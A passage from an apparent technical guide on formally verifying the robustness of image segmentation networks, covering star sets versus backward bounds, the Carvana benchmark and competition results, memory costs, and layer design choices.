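### One set for all pixels, or bounds for a chosen pixel

The main difference between the two approaches is that a star-set analysis produces a single output set, which gives every pixel's verdict and lets the user check afterwards whether two labels can change in the same image. Backward bounds cover only the properties that the user specified before the run, but the verifier can devote more computation to an important pixel without repeating the analysis for the others.

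| | Star sets | Backward linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Result | one set covering all outputs | one number per comparison |
| Checking another pixel | uses the finished set | one more row for each rival class |
| Main cost | linear programs and stored generators | rows for hidden units |
| Tightening one pixel | linear programs on logit differences, then a more precise run | better slopes or splits for that pixel |

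Verifying a single pixel can take much less computation than verifying the whole image, because the verifier needs ranges only for the hidden units that can affect that pixel. To verify every pixel, it can compute the ranges once and reuse them for all 53,760 comparisons. Slope searches and splits depend on the comparison, so the computation they require grows with the number of pixels that need them.

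It makes sense to run fast bound propagation on all pixels, then the slower branch-and-bound on selected ones. In an image of a road, for example, the user might run branch-and-bound only on pixels along a pedestrian's outline that bound propagation left undecided.

### The Carvana U-Net benchmark

Yonggang Luo and Jinyan Ma of the car maker Chongqing Changan proposed the Carvana benchmark for the 2022 competition. They noted that most verification benchmarks dealt with image classification, although driving systems often depend on detection and segmentation. The benchmark's images come from a dataset of 5,088 photographs of 318 cars.

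The benchmark has two simplified U-Nets. One has four convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU. The other adds an average-pooling layer and a transposed convolution. Both are far smaller than the 75-layer network that Kouvaros and colleagues analysed, but they still have between 275,000 and 373,000 neurons, because each layer produces whole arrays.

Each input has 31 × 47 pixels and four channels. Three channels hold the colours, and the fourth holds a mask that the model produced. The network outputs only the number of pixels whose labels match this mask. The property requires this number to stay above 1,314 out of 1,457 (about 90%) for every image within a radius of 1/255 or 3/255 (one or three grey levels).

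Building the count into the network avoids the problem of expressing it in VNN-LIB. The property file needs only one inequality, and the backward pass starts from one row instead of one per pixel. The proof also covers all pixels jointly, so no single image in the set can change more than about 10% of the labels. However, it doesn't verify individual pixels, so the network could still mislabel an entire wing mirror in an image that passes. Counting also requires a step function at each pixel, which outputs 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and the verifier must bound this additional nonlinearity.

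The proposers drew the test images from those on which the networks were about 99% accurate, so the results provide little evidence about harder photographs. The results list 72 instances, which at 300 seconds each take exactly the six hours allowed per benchmark. However, the description mentions only 16 images, which would give at most 64 instances with two networks and two radii.

Only three of the eleven tools in the competition solved any of them:

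| Tool | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 0 | 33 |
| MN-BaB | 19 | 0 | 53 |
| VeriNet | 3 | 0 | 69 |

α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet all combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound and use a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN was the fastest on all 39 instances. On one instance that all three solved, it took 2.3 seconds, compared with 28 for MN-BaB and 264 for VeriNet. VeriNet needed more than 250 seconds for each of its three proofs, so it might well have proved more instances with a longer time limit.

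No tool found a counterexample, so the other 33 instances may or may not be robust. The published results don't separate the two networks or the two radii, so it is unclear whether the failures are mostly at 3/255. They also can't be used to compare these methods with star sets, because NNV did not enter that year and nnenum has no results on this benchmark.

### Later competitions and current tools

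The organisers did not score Carvana in 2023, when α,β-CROWN again proved 39 instances. The scored benchmarks of 2024, 2025 and 2026 include no segmentation network. The closest is a small version of the object detector YOLO, which takes a 52 × 52 colour image and returns 125 numbers for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid. The property to verify is that at least one predicted box still identifies the object, which is weaker than requiring every pixel to keep its label. The latest competition results for segmentation are therefore three years old, and the verifiers have changed considerably since.

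Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of the current tools. The table combines these descriptions with results from the 2026 regular track, which had 3,373 instances. The last column counts wrong answers together with missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Method | Networks its developers mention | Solved | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch-and-bound | convolutional, residual, general computation graphs | 3,164 | 1 |
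| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch-and-bound | convolutional, recurrent, transformers | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | logic solving with bounds | none specified | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | star sets | convolutional, segmentation, recurrent | 1,991 | 0 |

Only NNV's description mentions segmentation. None of the four descriptions confirms support for both transposed convolution and concatenation, so a tool is worth testing on a small network with the same layers before using it on a U-Net. PyRAT's developers guarantee protection against rounding errors only for runs on a CPU, and they used a machine with a GPU in the 2026 competition.

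Marabou, a verifier that combines abstract interpretation with constraint solving, came third in 2024 but did not enter in 2025 or 2026. In 2024 its developers said it supported convolutional networks and residual connections.

Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, placed second in 2026. It solved 3,108 instances without a recorded error. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and branch-and-bound, so users may soon not have to choose between the approaches described here.

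### Wrong verdicts

A sound method can still give a wrong answer if its implementation has a bug. The competitions reveal such errors when one tool reports a proof and another produces a valid counterexample.

In 2022, the organisers recorded 41 errors by CGDTest, a testing tool that often reported that a property held when other tools had found a violation. In 2023, NeuralSAT received 35 penalties, all because it misread constraints in one benchmark's property files. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* also lists 35 penalties for NNV, 27 of them on a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts. Other tools disproved 27 instances of that benchmark, and NNV got credit for none of them. Some penalties may have been for a missing counterexample file rather than a false proof.

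The α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou gave unsound verdicts on vision transformers in 2024. This error is relevant to methods that rely on optimisation software. Marabou first computed DeepPoly-style bounds and then passed the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report no violation where the developers expected counterexamples.

Rounding makes some disagreements between tools hard to settle. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the input constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the input set. Since 2026, the image has to satisfy the constraints exactly. If its output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

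Cross-checking exposes a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample, and no tool found one on Carvana. MN-BaB confirmed 19 of the 39 proofs, and the other 20 depend on α,β-CROWN alone. Users can run their own check on a segmentation network by increasing the perturbation radius until an attack changes a pixel's label, then confirming that the verifier does not report that pixel as robust at the same radius.

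## Estimating memory before a run and reducing it

Star sets and backward bounds can take far more memory than the network. A short calculation before a run often shows whether the analysis can fit in the machine's memory and which layer will need the most.

### The size of a star set

Take a layer whose output has height h, width w and c channels. A star set with m generators stores one array of this size for the anchor and one for each generator. It therefore contains

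h × w × c × (m + 1)

numbers, plus the constraint matrix. Each number takes 8 bytes in double precision and 4 bytes in single precision.

For a 64 × 84 greyscale image in which every pixel can vary, the star set has 5,376 generators. If a convolution turns this image into 64 channels at full resolution, or 344,064 values, the star set takes 344,064 × 5,377 × 8 bytes, about 14.8 GB, before any ReLU adds a variable.

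Larger images can require far more memory than an ordinary computer has. With 19 classes and an output of 256 × 512 pixels, the logits form an array of 2,490,368 values. If every red, green and blue value of a 256 × 512 image can vary, the set has 393,216 generators and takes up about 3.9 TB even in single precision. HRNetV2, a street-scene network that Hashemi and colleagues tested, has an output of this size, but its input images have 1,024 × 2,048 pixels. Perturbing all 6.3 million input values would require about 63 TB for the logits alone, while the machine they used had 512 GB of main memory.

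The constraint matrix has one column per variable, and each unstable ReLU adds one column and three rows. The bounds on the input variables take little space if the verifier stores them as two lists. With 5,376 input variables and 3,441 unstable ReLUs (1% of the 64-channel layer), the matrix has 10,323 rows and 8,817 columns and takes 0.73 GB in double precision. With ten times as many unstable ReLUs, it takes about 33 GB.

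Most of these entries are zero in the early layers. After a single 3 × 3 convolution of a greyscale image, the three constraints for an unstable ReLU have at most 21 nonzero coefficients in total. A *sparse* format, which records only the nonzero numbers and their positions, would store about 72,000 coefficients instead of 91 million.

### Where the growth comes from

In an L∞ ball, every pixel adds a generator. Doubling the height and width of the image quadruples both the number of generators and the size of each one, so memory grows sixteenfold. For a cube of voxels, doubling the side multiplies memory by 64. Tumlin and colleagues accordingly name frame count and volume as the limits on their analysis of videos and scans.

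Each unstable ReLU adds a full-size generator to the star set, so the 3,441 unstable units in the example increase its size from 14.8 to 24.3 GB. Tran and colleagues warn that the approximate method usually saves time but not necessarily memory.

The decoder then enlarges every generator the earlier layers added. The table shows sizes through a small U-Net with two average-pooling steps and one convolution and ReLU at each stage. The sizes are for double precision, with 1% of the units in each ReLU layer assumed unstable, and exclude the constraint matrix.

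| Stage | Array | Generators | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, full resolution | 64 × 84 × 64 | 8,817 | 24.3 GB |
| Encoder, half resolution | 32 × 42 × 128 | 10,537 | 14.5 GB |
| Deepest layer | 16 × 21 × 256 | 11,397 | 7.8 GB |
| Decoder, half resolution | 32 × 42 × 128 | 13,117 | 18.1 GB |
| Concatenation, full resolution | 64 × 84 × 128 | 13,117 | 72.2 GB |
| Decoder, full resolution | 64 × 84 × 64 | 16,558 | 45.6 GB |
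| Logits for 11 classes | 64 × 84 × 11 | 16,558 | 7.8 GB |

The largest set is nine times the size of the final one, so an estimate based on the logits alone would be far too low. The convolution after the concatenation also needs memory for its output while its input is still in use, which brings the total to about 108 GB. Before the concatenation, the verifier must keep the encoder sets for the skip connections while it processes the deeper layers.

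The number of unstable ReLUs is unknown before the run, but two quick calculations can bound it. Counting the units whose intervals cross zero gives an upper bound. Running the network on a few hundred images from the input set gives a lower bound, because a unit that is positive for one image and negative for another is unstable. If even the lower bound leads to a set that is too large for memory, the run will fail unless the settings change.

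### Memory for the linear programs

The linear program for finding the range of one value uses only one number from each generator, but it includes every variable and constraint accumulated so far, so the linear programs are largest in the decoder. Solvers usually make their own copy of the constraint matrix, and their intermediate matrices can have more nonzero entries than the original.

Parallel solving can multiply this memory use. If 32 processes each hold a copy of the 0.73 GB matrix, they need 23 GB in total. Stuart and Duggirala avoid some of this duplication by keeping the anchor, generators and constraints in shared memory, where each process reads what it needs to build its own program. Some of their kidney runs still ran out of memory, and they suspect that both the stored set and the solver contributed.

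### Memory for backward bounds

In backward bound propagation, the rows of coefficients take up the memory. A 64 × 84 image with 11 classes needs 53,760 rows, and each row has 344,064 coefficients at a 64-channel layer, so keeping them all at once takes 74 GB in single precision. Bounds for hidden units can take even more. The lower bounds alone take 473 GB when a row for every unit in one such layer is passed back to another layer of the same size.

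Verifying even a small classifier can take a lot of memory. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that CROWN used more than 12 GB to verify one 32 × 32 colour image on a four-layer convolutional network. The paper proposes a relaxed version of CROWN whose memory use grows only linearly with network size.

Searching for good slopes takes more memory, because α,β-CROWN stores slopes for each unit, comparison and part of a split problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this on a small digit classifier. The weights took about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, with 4,096 parts of the problem in each batch.

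Another way to reduce memory is to divide the weights between two graphics processors, each of which assembles a layer's full weights only when it needs them. In tests on wide, fully connected networks, this lowered peak memory per processor by 34% to 39% and left the bounds unchanged. It saved nothing on a convolutional classifier with 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Segmentation networks resemble that classifier more closely, because convolutions reuse a few weights at every position.

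### Choosing a smaller problem

The table shows how several changes would affect the 14.8 GB star set from the first example.

| Change | Size before the first ReLU | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 7.4 GB | larger rounding errors |
| Noise only in an 8 × 8 patch | 179 MB | no guarantee for noise elsewhere |
| Sparse storage | about 37 MB | smaller savings in later layers |
| A 15 × 15 crop around one pixel | 26 MB | a separate run for each pixel |
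| Brightness only | 5.5 MB | covers only uniform changes |

A brightness set starts with a single generator, but unstable ReLUs can still make it large. If 1% of the units in the 64-channel layer were unstable, they would add 9.5 GB. A brightness set will usually produce fewer unstable ReLUs than an L∞ ball of the same radius.

A crop keeps the original property because each output pixel depends only on a limited area of the input, its *receptive field*, so noise elsewhere cannot change its label. For a network whose receptive field is 15 × 15 pixels, the verifier can analyse each output pixel with 225 input variables instead of 5,376. The crop must include the true neighbouring values, because padding its edges with zeros would change the result everywhere except at the real border of the image.

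Neighbouring crops overlap, so verifying all 5,376 pixels separately repeats much of the work. Larger tiles would repeat less but need more memory. Cropping may not help in a deep U-Net. In the original U-Net, a unit in the deepest layer depends on 140 × 140 pixels, more than a whole 64 × 84 image.

### Storing only the numbers that matter

Varying one pixel changes at most 576 of the 344,064 output values of a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 channels, so the rest of that pixel's generator is zero. If a sparse format uses 8 bytes for each nonzero value and 4 for its position, all 5,376 generators take about 37 MB.

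Sparse storage saves less memory as later layers spread the effect of each pixel. If each nonzero entry takes 1.5 times as much memory in a sparse array as in an ordinary one, the sparse array becomes larger once more than two-thirds of its entries are nonzero. Pooling and the decoder may make the arrays in a segmentation network that dense.

In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues tested sparse ImageStars on four VGG16 problems, with 200 to 3,000 perturbed pixels and a radius of 0.001/255. Their Python tool, also called StarV, finished all four with sparse ImageStars, while ordinary ImageStars ran out of memory on every one. The fastest sparse version took about 11 minutes for 200 pixels and just over two hours for 3,000. VGG16 has no decoder, so the savings may be smaller for a U-Net.

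In the same experiments, with 20 perturbed pixels, the ordinary ImageStar took up to 0.59 GB, close to the 0.54 GB that the formula gives for VGG16's first layer. The sparse version took 38.91 MB. With 200 pixels, the final set had 358 generators, which would take about 9 GB at that layer. Yet the ordinary ImageStar ran out of memory on a computer with 126 GB, probably because of temporary copies or other working memory. A wide margin above the formula's estimate is therefore sensible.

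Sparse storage can also be slower when memory is not a problem. On the largest of three digit classifiers, the sparse version took 0.53 seconds at the mildest setting, while the ordinary version took 0.19 seconds.

Dropping generators that have become entirely zero also saves memory, but the bounds may be looser if the user then renames variables at a skip connection. Few generators will be zero after the first layer of the example, where one pixel affects up to 576 units. More may be zero when a large perturbation makes many units unstable.

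StarV can also remove older variables according to their depth in the network, which discards some of the dependencies between values. In tests on recurrent networks, which process sequences, the runs that combined this reduction with estimated ranges proved the fewest cases.

### Using the small windows of convolutions

Backward rows are sparse in the same way. After three 3 × 3 convolutions, a row covers 7 × 7 positions, which hold 3,136 coefficients in a layer with 64 channels. Storing only those coefficients reduces memory in the earlier example from 473 GB to 4.3 GB.

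*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a tool built around this idea. It gathers the needed coefficients into small dense matrices, which graphics processors can multiply quickly. The paper reports that standard GPU implementations ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons, while GPUPoly verified a 34-layer image classifier with about a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds. Each type of layer needs specialised code, and the tool covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks but not the concatenations of a U-Net.

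*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies the same principle to tighter backward bounds, which account for how the inputs to a layer interact. A full table of interactions for a 64 × 84 greyscale image would have 28.9 million entries. But with a 3 × 3 filter, two pixels interact only if they fall in the same window, so each pixel has at most 25 nonzero entries. The paper's GPU code computes and stores only these entries, which makes the tighter bounds practical for convolutional layers.

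### Batches, intervals and precision

The simplest way to reduce the memory needed for backward bounds is to process output pixels in batches. A batch of 1,000 rows takes 1.4 GB at the 64-channel layer, compared with 74 GB for all 53,760 rows. The bounds do not change, but the verifier has to make 54 passes.

Batching pixels saves less memory with star sets, because the sets become large before the output. A verifier can instead pass the generators through a linear layer in batches, since the layer treats each one separately. The remaining generators can be stored in main memory or on disk, but moving them back and forth takes time.

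Computing the hidden-layer bounds with intervals also saves memory. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) uses intervals for all intermediate bounds, so it only has to propagate the rows for the final comparisons backwards. A segmentation network still has tens of thousands of these rows, while a classifier has few, so the verifier also has to process them in batches.

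Using intervals for some hidden units can severely reduce precision. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did this to avoid extra communication when they divided the backward coefficients between two processors, which cut peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 GB in one test. On digit classifiers, the lower bounds differed from the originals by almost nothing with two layers, by 5.6 with four and by 792 with six. The six-layer bound would be too loose for most comparisons between logits. It is therefore better to use intervals only in the first few layers, or only to identify stable units.

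For star sets, restarting from intervals after the early layers can increase memory use, because the new set needs a generator for every value that can vary. At the deepest layer in the U-Net example, the new set could need 86,016 generators instead of 11,397.

Single precision halves the memory either method needs, and NNV's segmentation tutorial uses it for the input set. The added rounding error matters most when perturbations are small. For a pixel value just below 1, rounding can move each end of its range by up to 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible for a radius of 0.005 but nearly 1% of the 0.001/255 radius in the VGG16 tests. Rounding errors also build up in later layers, so a very narrow margin between two logits is worth rechecking in double precision.

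### Faster hardware

Stuart and Duggirala cut the total time for 11 kidney tests from about 107 hours to 10 by running convolutions on a graphics processor and solving linear programs in parallel.

Faster hardware does not reduce the size of the set, and a graphics processor usually has less memory than the computer it runs in. The one used in the experiments had 24 GB, while the computer had 256 GB of main memory. The 14.8 GB set would fit on the graphics processor, but a convolution that produces another set of the same size would not, because the two sets together take up 29.6 GB.

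### How a failed run looks

A run that exceeds the available memory usually stops with an error and returns no verdicts, even for pixels that would have been easy to prove. If the computer moves data to disk instead, the run may slow down so much that it reaches its time limit. Monitoring memory use during the run helps to show whether a lack of memory caused a timeout.

The type of failure can change as the input set grows. In the VGG16 tests, nnenum solved the problems with 200 and 400 perturbed pixels, timed out after 12 hours with 1,000, and ran out of memory with 3,000.

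Memory use also depends on how far each pixel can change. In the ImageStar paper, Tran and colleagues tested their own version of DeepPoly on a large digit classifier with nine darkening sets, and it ran out of memory on four. At all three brightness thresholds, it finished when pixels could range from zero to 0.5% of their original value but ran out of memory when the upper limit was 1.5%.

A run can also finish without proving much. Tumlin and colleagues tried the approximate star method on 30 problems from OVAL21, a benchmark of convolutional networks. It found violations in 10 problems, proved none, left 14 unknown and timed out on the other six.

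When most pixels are unknown, the memory-saving settings may be the cause. If the receptive field is small enough, the user can pick a few unknown pixels and analyse a crop around each one in full precision, without intervals for the hidden layers. If this analysis shows that those pixels are robust, the settings were too coarse for the original run.

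## Choosing layers and settings: the experiments on digit images

The time and memory a proof needs depend heavily on how many unstable ReLUs the network produces, so it helps to choose layers with verification in mind. In their 2021 segmentation study, Tran and colleagues recommend average pooling for shrinking arrays, transposed convolutions for enlarging them, and as few ReLU layers as possible. They report that networks built this way were accurate, more robust to attack and easier to verify. They also found that relaxed reachability saves a lot of time on networks whose ReLU layers take up most of the analysis time.

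Pal and colleagues included five of these networks in their 2023 benchmark and trained three more. They give the layers and accuracy of all eight, so readers can check how far the networks support the recommendations.

### The images

MNIST is a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images, each showing one handwritten digit. M2NIST images are 64 × 84 pixels and contain up to three non-overlapping digits. The labels are the ten digits and the background.

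M2NIST was made for teaching and has only 5,000 images. According to the NNV team's code repository for the 2021 study, this was too few to train a reasonable network, so the team generated another 50,000 for training and kept the original 5,000 for testing. Pal and colleagues instead report 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, so the old and new networks may have been tested on different images.

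Both datasets are easy compared with photographs. Pal and colleagues note that the digits are isolated and sharp, with little clutter. A layer choice that does not reduce accuracy here could still reduce it on street scenes.

### The eight networks

The table matches the layer diagrams in the benchmark to the network names, mostly by the number of layers. Two M2NIST names don't include a layer count, but `m2nist avg iou75` scores almost the same as `m2nist avg 22` on every measure, so it is probably the other network with 22 layers.

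"ReLU positions" is the height times the width of each ReLU layer's array, summed over all ReLU layers. Multiplying each layer's term by its number of channels before summing gives the number of ReLU units. For the networks with transposed convolutions, the figures assume that pooling halves the height and width and that the transposed convolutions double them back.

| Network | Layers | ReLU layers | Average pooling | Transposed convolutions | ReLU positions | Mean IoU |
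|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mnist 21 iou83` | 21 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2,352 | 0.834 |
| `mnist avg 21` | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1,029 | 0.868 |
| `mnist 16` | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1,568 | 0.838 |
| `m2nist avg iou62` | 16 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 16,128 | 0.621 |
| `m2nist avg iou75` | 22 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20,832 | 0.750 |
| `m2nist avg 22` | 22 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20,832 | 0.750 |
| `m2nist iou72 24` | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 26,880 | 0.727 |
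| `m2nist avg 24` | 24 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7,392 | 0.832 |

Pal and colleagues also report a weighted IoU, which weights each class by its number of pixels. Background dominates this score, which lies between 0.943 and 0.966 for all eight networks, so mean IoU is more useful for choosing between them. The number in a file name is the mean IoU, although it is described in the repository as the weighted IoU. For `m2nist avg iou62`, the mean is 0.621 and the weighted score is 0.946.

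The mean IoU of `m2nist avg 24` looks too high. This network mislabels 2.93% of all pixels, compared with 2.03% for `m2nist avg 22`. Both correctly label about 98% of the pixels in an average class, so most of their errors must be background pixels labelled as digits. Such errors lower the digits' IoU, so the network with more errors should have the lower mean IoU, unless its errors are concentrated in a few digits. A misprint or a different test set could also explain the figure.

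### How far the networks support the recommendations

The evidence that combining pooling with transposed convolutions improves accuracy is fairly consistent but limited. The one MNIST network with both has the highest mean IoU of the three MNIST networks. On M2NIST, the three networks with both score higher than the two that lack this combination. `m2nist avg iou62` has average pooling and only three ReLU layers but no transposed convolutions, and it is the least accurate of all, so average pooling and few ReLU layers are not enough for high accuracy.

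No two networks differ in only one of the recommended choices. The closest pair is `mnist 16` and `mnist 21 iou83`, but `mnist 16` has three fewer convolutions and one fewer normalisation layer as well as one fewer ReLU layer. Its mean IoU is 0.838, compared with 0.834 for the larger network, so leaving out these layers did not reduce accuracy. `m2nist avg 24` has four ReLU layers and `m2nist avg 22` has eight, but `m2nist avg 24` also has two more convolutions and four normalisation layers.

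No network in the benchmark is described as using max-pooling, so the results cannot show whether average pooling is more accurate or easier to verify. The argument for average pooling is that star sets handle it exactly, while max-pooling usually needs an approximation.

Comparing the networks also doesn't separate the effect of pooling from that of transposed convolutions. A network that shrinks its arrays has to enlarge them again to label every pixel, so the two usually come together. The alternative is to keep the arrays at full size and use dilated convolutions to cover a wide area. Star sets handle both transposed and dilated convolutions exactly, so neither is more precise. The advantage of transposed convolutions is probably that the network can apply its ReLUs to smaller arrays.

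### Where the ReLUs are matters more than how many layers there are

`mnist avg 21` has fewer ReLU positions than `mnist 16`, even though it has three ReLU layers and `mnist 16` has two. The ReLU layers of `mnist avg 21` work on arrays of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7, which gives 784 + 196 + 49 = 1,029 positions. Both ReLU layers of `mnist 16` work on 28 × 28 arrays, which gives 1,568. `mnist avg 21` could still have more ReLU units if its deeper layers have many more channels, so it is best to count units rather than positions.

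The same calculation shows that the full-size ReLU layers are the ones to remove first. These three layers contain 16,128 (77%) of the 20,832 positions in `m2nist avg 22`. Removing one of them would save 5,376 positions, compared with 336 for one of the two deepest layers.

In `mnist avg 21` and `m2nist avg 24`, there are no ReLUs after the deepest part of the network. The last ReLU works on the smallest array, and only transposed convolutions, normalisation and an ordinary convolution follow before the softmax. All of these layers except the softmax are affine, which has two benefits for a star-set analysis:

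- The verifier makes no approximation in the decoder, so all the looseness in the final set comes from the encoder.
- The set gains no new generators in the decoder, where each one takes up the most memory.

Such a decoder can only compute a weighted sum of the values in the deepest layer, so it might not capture fine boundaries well in complex images. This doesn't seem to matter on MNIST, since `mnist avg 21` is the most accurate of the three networks.

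### Smaller networks are not always easier to prove robust

Results for digit classifiers suggest that size alone is a poor basis for choosing a network. Tran and colleagues tested their tool StarV on small, medium and large MNIST classifiers under a brightening attack. The table gives the results for a brightness threshold of 240 and the lowest attack strength, 0.005. Both tools proved the same percentage of images robust.

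| Classifier | Proved robust | Time in StarV | Time in NNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 73% | 0.149 s | 0.335 s |
| Medium | 90% | 0.236 s | 0.906 s |
| Large | 99% | 0.288 s | 0.942 s |

The large classifier took longer to analyse but was much easier to prove robust, likely because larger networks can learn wider margins between the logits, which leave more room for approximation error. The same could happen in segmentation, so a network with few ReLUs is a good choice only if its margins are wide enough.

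Run times also depend heavily on the software. Both tools use ImageStars, but StarV was two to four times faster in these tests and up to seven times faster in others. Networks' run times can therefore be compared only if they were measured with the same tool on the same computer.

### The best upsampling layer depends on the verifier

Transposed convolution suits NNV, which has an exact rule for it, but other tools may not have one. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) analyses networks whose decoders rebuild an image from transmitted symbols. Its bound-propagation method had no rule for transposed convolutions, and adding one would have been difficult, so the paper replaces each of them with nearest-neighbour upsampling, which repeats every value, followed by an ordinary convolution.

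The paper proves that this combination is always equivalent to some transposed convolution. In one dimension, the filter of the equivalent layer is the convolution of a row of ones with the ordinary filter v:

w = (1, …, 1) ∗ v

The number of ones equals the upsampling factor. The transposed convolution from the earlier section, with filter (1, 2, 1) and stride 2, is an example. For the input (1, 3), nearest-neighbour upsampling gives (1, 1, 3, 3). Applying the filter (1, 1) to this, with zeros beyond both ends, gives (1, 2, 4, 6, 3), the same result as the transposed convolution before adding the bias.

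Some transposed filters have no equivalent ordinary filter. With a stride of 2, an ordinary filter (a, b) corresponds to the transposed filter (a, a + b, b). The middle weight must be the sum of the other two, so no ordinary filter corresponds to (1, 5, 1). Replacing the layers of a trained network can therefore change its outputs, and the new network usually has to be retrained. The proof then applies to the new network, not the original.

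### Darkening one to five pixels

Pal and colleagues also give sample verification results for the three MNIST networks. They applied their darkening attack to 100 random images, lowering up to five bright pixels in each by at most one grey level. They used NNV's approximate star method and plotted the results, averaged over the three networks.

| Measure | Range over one to five attacked pixels |
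|---|---|
| Robustness value (RV), as a fraction | 0.99985 to 1 |
| Robustness sensitivity (RS) | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Robust IoU | 0.97 to 1 |
| Pixels not proved robust, per image | 0 to 0.12 |

These ranges come from the plots' axes, so the actual values may span slightly less. RV and robust IoU both fell as the number of attacked pixels grew.

An average of 0.12 undecided pixels per image is about 12 of the 78,400 pixels in 100 images. No pixel could be non-robust, because the input set includes the original image.

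The scores measure whether pixels keep the same labels, not whether the labels are correct. The three networks mislabel about 3% of pixels, or about 23 per image, before any attack. If the scores followed the benchmark's definition, which requires robust pixels to have the correct label, RV could hardly be above 0.97.

Robust IoU falls much further than RV, probably because a single undecided pixel can add a class with a score of zero to the average. An MNIST image normally has two classes, so adding a third with a score of zero lowers the image's score from 1 to about 0.67. If this happened in about 9% of the images, the mean would fall to 0.97. Pal and colleagues interpret the decline as evidence that the attack harms segmentation, but the verifier may have been unable to decide these few pixels.

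The paper also reports that sensitivity doesn't follow a steady trend, and attributes this to the nature of the attack. Chance is a simpler explanation. With one attacked pixel, a sensitivity of 0.01 to 0.03 means only three to nine undecided pixels across all 300 analyses, so a few more or fewer would change the trend.

If pixel values are whole grey levels, each attacked pixel has two possible values, so five pixels give at most 2⁵ = 32 images. Running the network on all of them would determine every label exactly, and would take at most 9,600 runs for 100 images and three networks. The only other inputs the proof covers are those with fractional brightness values in between.

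These results therefore show that NNV can analyse the three networks, but give little evidence of how robust the networks are to larger changes. Readers also can't use the results to test the recommendations about layers, because the plots average over all three networks. Pal and colleagues give no run times and no verification results for the five M2NIST networks.

### Choosing a network and its settings

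When training a new network, the best-supported starting point is an encoder with average pooling and a decoder of transposed convolutions, with ReLUs at full size only where accuracy requires them. The case for this design rests more on how star sets work than on experimental evidence, so it is worth training an alternative and comparing the two. A fair comparison would change one layer choice at a time and use the same test images, input sets and tool. Training each version several times would show whether a difference is larger than the variation between training runs.

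Mean IoU, preferably with a separate score for each class, is a good first filter for candidate networks. A rough count of unstable ReLUs on a few images then shows for which networks verification is likely to fit in memory. Verification can run out of memory even on small images. NNV's segmentation tutorial lists an M2NIST network with 6.8 million parameters among the models on which both star sets and α,β-CROWN did so.

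If the network can't be retrained, the remaining choices are the input set and the relaxation factor. When only a handful of pixels change, and only by whole grey levels, testing every possible image is simpler than a proof. A brightness set is a sensible next step because it has only one variable. An L∞ ball around an M2NIST image has thousands of variables, so success with five attacked pixels doesn't show that verification will work on the ball.

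Measuring how much time each layer takes before raising the relaxation factor shows how much the change could save. If the linear programs in the ReLU layers take 90% of the run time, skipping 80% of them can save up to 72% of the total, provided that the looser bounds do not create more undecided units later. If the programs take only 30%, the saving is at most 24%, and a lower factor is usually the better choice.

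## The largest segmentation networks analysed without sampling

The table compares segmentation networks for which researchers have computed guarantees that cover every image in an input set, not just a random sample. A dash means the publications do not give the figure.

| | Digit networks | Carvana U-Nets | Runway U-Net | Kidney U-Net | Lipschitz DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 to 24 | – | 75 | – | – |
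| Parameters | – | – | about 2 million | – | – |
| Nonlinear units | – | 275,000 to 373,000 neurons | about 1.6 million | about 460,000 | – |
| Input | up to 64 × 84 | 31 × 47, 4 channels | 112 × 112 | 32 × 32 × 32 | 1,024 × 1,024, colour |
| Output | 11 logits per pixel | one pixel count | 16 heatmaps | one label per voxel | one label per pixel |
| Perturbation | darkening | noise of 1/255 or 3/255 | noise, brightness, contrast | darkening, beam hardening, patch | noise of limited total size |
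| Free variables | up to 5 | 4,371 | 1 or 12,544 | 1 to 50 | 3,145,728 |
| Method | star sets | linear bounds, splitting | linear bounds, splitting, integer programs | star sets | built-in limit on logit changes |
| Outcome | over 99.9% of pixels proved on the 28 × 28 networks | 39 of 72 instances proved | 152 of 180 queries proved, 16 refuted | 31 of 38 runs finished | 81.8% pixel accuracy guaranteed |

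The 2023 runway network still appears to be the largest ordinary segmentation network analysed by propagating sets or bounds. In their 2026 paper on NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues write that exact verification fails on high-dimensional segmentation, and they use sampling for their lung X-ray networks. The DeepLabV3 network takes much larger images, but its designers constrained its layers during training so that a very simple bound would work.

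### Boeing's runway network

Boeing built a prototype that estimates an aircraft's position and orientation during landing from a camera image. A U-Net first locates 16 points on the runway: the four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. A geometric algorithm called Perspective-n-Point then compares the points' positions in the image with their known positions on the ground to work out where the camera is. Perspective-n-Point is sensitive to misplaced points, so a U-Net error can lead to a poor estimate.

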